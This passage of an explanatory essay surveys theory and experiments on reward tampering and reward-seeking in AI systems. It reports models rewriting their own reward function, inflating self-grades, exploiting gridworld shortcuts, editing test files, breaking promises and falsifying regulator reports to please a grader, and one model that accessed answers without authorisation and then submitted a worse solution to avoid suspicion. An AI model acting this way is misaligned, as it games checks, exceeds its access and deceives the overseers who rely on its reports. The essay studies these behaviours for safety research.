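This happens because the agent discounts future rewards. At the start, everything it could gain from step 67 onward is worth less than 0.01 to it. It can therefore hand control to a version of itself that will stop trying at step 67 and still be within 0.01 of a perfect plan. Tětek and colleagues prove that their limit is nearly exact by constructing such an agent. Each version picks the next, and they all act well until a cut-off and badly forever after. If ε is zero, the deterioration disappears and their result reduces to Theorem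 16, the 2016 proof that a perfect agent does not make itself worse.

Yampolskiy's argument depends on errors of choice. He says his 99% machine sometimes mispredicts the consequences of a change. In this model, an agent with wrong beliefs about the world still knows exactly how each new version of itself would behave. An agent that misjudges the pill does not know this, so it may pick a successor that acts badly. That makes it more like the agent with imperfect choices, even though misprediction sounds like an error of belief. His argument is therefore strongest when the machine is wrong about itself, and much weaker if its only errors are about the world.

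Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody can correct it, and they stress that not every such agent would do this badly. Their result does not show that such a machine would fail immediately after being turned on. Measured with the agent's own discounting from the start, the total loss is at most 0.01. The loss matters to owners who care about the distant future and used discounting only to make planning easier. For them, a small error removes the guarantee in Theorem 16, but the result does not establish how likely a failure is.

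### From "unsolved" to "unsolvable"

In 2014 Yampolskiy argued only that the problem was "still far from being completely solved". *Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2021 survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, goes further and classifies the "unsolvability of reward corruption" as proven. It says that problems such as wireheading, faulty sensors and badly specified rewards are impossible to solve without simplifying assumptions.

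The proof they cite comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies an agent that has to learn what is valuable from rewards that may be false. Each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which may differ. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew all the facts would. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

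The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world. A state with a true reward of 0.9 in one has a true reward of 0.1 in the other, but the corruption also differs, so the observed rewards are identical. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns 90 points of true reward over 100 steps in one world, it earns 10 in the other.

Their example is a household robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. A person can see that this reward is false, but the robot cannot rule out that the shower reward is real and the reward for baking cakes is false.

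Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because if any kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. The theorem does not settle the dispute about refusal, since it concerns learning a goal from unreliable rewards, not whether an agent that already has the right utility function would corrupt it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can do almost as badly as possible even when only a few states are corrupt and good rewards are plentiful. The same is true of an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. If it cannot check which states are corrupt, it may settle in one of them.

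The agent could avoid this problem by learning about a state while it is somewhere else. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really valuable. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from more than 2q other states by majority vote, or from a single state that its designers have made safe. With one corrupt state, three independent reports are enough. If the agent can check every state this way, its average regret falls to zero over time. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can't do this because it learns a state's reward only by being in that state.

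Another approach is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the states with high observed rewards instead of always going to the highest. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common, the average regret is at most about 0.06, compared with a worst possible regret close to 1. This version assumes the agent can reach any state and stay there.

These solutions assume that the number of corrupt states is limited. That is plausible for a faulty sensor, but harder to justify for a machine that can create new corrupt states by tampering with its sensors or deceiving the people it asks. Someone would have to secure enough sources of feedback against the machine, which is the security problem Yampolskiy raised in 2014. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge both solutions and conclude that probabilistic guarantees of safety are attainable but complete ones are not.

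Yampolskiy (2020) argued more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "safer" AI. He pointed out that nobody had shown the control problem to be solvable even in principle. That does not show it is unsolvable, and he tried to prove that it is. However, Brcic and Yampolskiy describe his proof as not fully rigorous and as holding only "under degenerate conditions". The proof rules out perfect control by literal commands, and the same reasoning would rule out such control over any sufficiently complex agent, including a human.

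In September 2026 Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification that people could not control a general superintelligence, because they would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake. He called for a permanent ban on building one and for using narrow AI tools to solve particular problems instead.

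## Whether AI systems trained on reward tamper with it

Eurisko, Yampolskiy's only machine example, could not predict the results of changing itself. Today's language models are a better test of whether AI systems tamper with their reward, because they can reason about their own training and about where a plan will lead. If the researchers who expected AI systems to refuse to tamper were right, a model whose goal is to do its task should leave its reward mechanism alone even when it can reach it, whereas Yampolskiy's view implies that a capable model should sometimes corrupt the mechanism, either by mistake or because it found an easier way to score.

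Both predictions depend on the model's goal, and developers don't write a utility function into a language model. They first train it to predict text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting model's goal might be to do the task, to get a high score from the grader, or some mixture of the two.

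### What reward does during training

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that reward shapes a system without normally becoming its main goal. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do it, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. The robot later works out what the button does. Turner asks why it would want to press the button itself, since its training hasn't taught it to act for the sake of the button's effects. If training has made it care about putting trash away, it can also foresee that pressing the button would make it stop, so it has the same reason to refuse as Gandhi has to refuse the pill.

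Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object there, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. Some theorems guarantee maximum reward in the long run, but only for a learner that explores far more than a real one could. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so it may never find out how rewarding the button is.

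Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He expected trained systems to value reward only weakly, alongside stronger goals.

In a comment on Turner's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that choosing whatever seems likely to be rewarded will tend to outscore trying to do the task, so training will favour it over time. For example, if a grader accepts faked answers to a few problems that are too hard for the model, a model that tries to satisfy the grader will pass where one that tries to solve the problems fails. Christiano thought limited exploration would protect the task goal only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition.

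Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, answered that a small advantage in reward may not determine which policy training produces. Other features of the training algorithm can favour the lower-scoring policy, and an agent that already cares about its task may avoid experiences that would change its mind. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often graders make mistakes and how easily models find them.

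Turner has since given up one of his arguments. He had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so other goals would form first. But language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In his follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. He adds that a model that hard-codes test answers is exploiting a badly specified task, which does not show that it values the reward signal. Olli Järviniemi, in a later review of the 2022 essay, agreed that reward is not by definition a system's goal, but thought that various forms of reward-seeking were very likely.

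### When the model controls its own score

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of reward tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. Some did, although nobody had trained them to. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues report that the models did this in less than 1% of trials, and that neither retraining them on honest behaviour nor training them to be harmless eliminated it.

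Turner counts the low rate as support for his view. The rate is less reassuring if a model gets many opportunities to tamper, and Yampolskiy made the same point about a machine that is right 99% of the time. Uuk and colleagues rate the experiment as "weakly plausible" evidence of reward hacking, in which they include tampering. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They mainly doubt whether the behaviour would appear without such artificial training.

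Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, who cite Yampolskiy's paper, gave models direct control of their reward. They used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. For summaries, "accuracy" meant overlap with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

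- **Control:** the model answers, and an external score is its reward.
- **Honest:** the model also grades its own answer, but the external score is still its reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model grades its own answer, and that grade is its reward.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition approached 1 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under external grading, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades but neglected its tasks less, and it still got about 75% of the arithmetic right.

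In the Honest condition, the models saw the same self-grading prompt as in Selfgrade, but their grades did not determine their reward. Their grades for summaries still exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 in Selfgrade. The link to reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 excess, and the rest is overconfidence that the models showed without it. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the Honest models were not overconfident.

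Inflation for film reviews in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks such as summarisation make inflation more attractive. Film reviews may simply have left less room for it, because a model that judges 80% of reviews correctly cannot overstate its accuracy by more than 0.20.

They also prove a lemma that predicts grade inflation. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the agent can always take a manipulating action worth 1, and that honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Manipulating at every step is worth

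1/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Doing one step of honest work first is worth at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, so manipulation is always better, however much the agent values the future. If γ is 0.9 and r is 0.2, the values are 10 and 9.2. The result matches Ring and Orseau's inequality for a reinforcement learner that is certain it has a delusion box.

The lemma identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner and Christiano disagree about whether a trained model will look for that behaviour, and this experiment does not settle the question. The models were prompted for a grade, and higher grades earned more reward, so training made high grades more likely. The reward no longer depended on the summary, so training could not favour good summaries over bad ones. None of this required the models to understand their situation or to want reward.

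The experiment shows reward tampering, but the experimenters gave the model a way to change its reward, much as Olds gave his rats a lever. A model that sought out a way itself would first have to discover that it could change its reward, and then choose to do that instead of the task. The result still matters in practice because developers increasingly have models grade their own work. Africa and Ting recommend keeping these grades separate from the reward, but warn that this may not be enough for a more capable model, which might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

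### Shortcuts that models find for themselves

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small games from 2017 in which an agent moves around a map. Some games have both a reward that the agent observes and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. The prompts described the map and the possible moves but not the objective.

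In Tomato Watering, the game about tampering, the agent is supposed to water plants but can use a bucket to make them all look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of 3.41. For Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, both figures were 5.01, so it gained nothing from false observations.

The gap for GPT-5-mini is consistent with tampering, but it does not show intent. The model did not know the objective and may not have understood the bucket. In another game, a misunderstanding earned Qwen3-235B-Thinking an excellent safety score. It did not avoid its off-switch because it had mistaken the switch for an object to collect.

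Çağatan and Zhao did not train any models on Tomato Watering, so their training results are about reward hacking. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrows on a track in the right direction. It can collect this reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. GPT-5-mini did this without any training on the game. Smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did not do it at first but learned to during training. The two largest ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

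Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models were good enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, then stopped trying alternatives. In another game, where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, the models settled on the shortcut even when the prompt encouraged them to explore. Neither a longer record of their moves nor more precise feedback on each step helped.

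The reward itself may also explain the result in Boat Race. In their figures, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without training, had a hidden score of about 48 but an observed reward of only 24, hardly more than the loop earned. Even if a smaller model had discovered laps, it would have earned little more by completing them than by looping. This supports Turner's point that training favours anything that goes along with reward, and it shows how a system can hack its reward without any lasting desire for it.

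### Whether models follow the grader

A model that tries to satisfy its grader and a model that tries to do its task will behave identically if the grader rewards exactly the right things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They define "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

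They started with trivial choices in programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and papers in which OpenAI's grader rewarded one style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the other. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies adopt the style they believe the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

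Højmark and colleagues put the claims in training documents because a model that read them in a prompt might recognise a test. They included a second authority because models that learned about only one authority's preference often assumed others shared it. To check the method, they trained models to please the grader, the leadership or users. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

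They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. As the run went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership and a fictional EU law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader.

A further test concerned honesty. The model could finish a coding task only by using a forbidden tool, after promising a supervisor that it would never use it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed this. The models broke their promise at these rates:

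| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the files that tested their work. They call this reward hacking, but it is also reward tampering because the tests determined the reward. Here the models discovered this way of getting reward during training, which then reinforced it. On one choice of style, beliefs about the grader changed the behaviour of the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi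 K2.5, a Chinese open model, the average rose from 2 to 15.

These results favour Christiano's reply. Reward-seeking grew during ordinary reinforcement learning, and a swing of 78 points is hard to reconcile with a weak, secondary interest in reward. But the results do not show that o3 became a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because a model that satisfies the grader by breaking its promise also finishes the task, so it never has to choose between the two.

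Another of the study's tests comes closer to that choice. The user asks for an odd or even number, but according to a note in the prompt, the grader rewards the opposite. In one hand-picked example, a late o3 checkpoint gave the kind of number the grader rewarded. Across the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The first kind of model would resist losing its goal, like any realistic agent, and would have a reason to take control of the grader.

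### Evidence from newer models

Højmark and colleagues summarise several reports from 2026 of related behaviour in more capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model in the same set-up. This is reward hacking, since the model learned about the tests without changing how they computed the score.

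Anthropic reported that a model in its Claude Mythos Preview tests gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. Its stated reason was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model optimising only for its score would have had no reason to lower it unless it expected to be penalised if caught. The behaviour looks more like a response to how a checker would judge the work.

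A model can also take account of its grader without mentioning it. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning referred to one. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easy to hack from tasks that were not, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, so at least some of its reward depended on taking the grader into account. Turner's robot, by contrast, could earn all of its reward by thinking only about trash.
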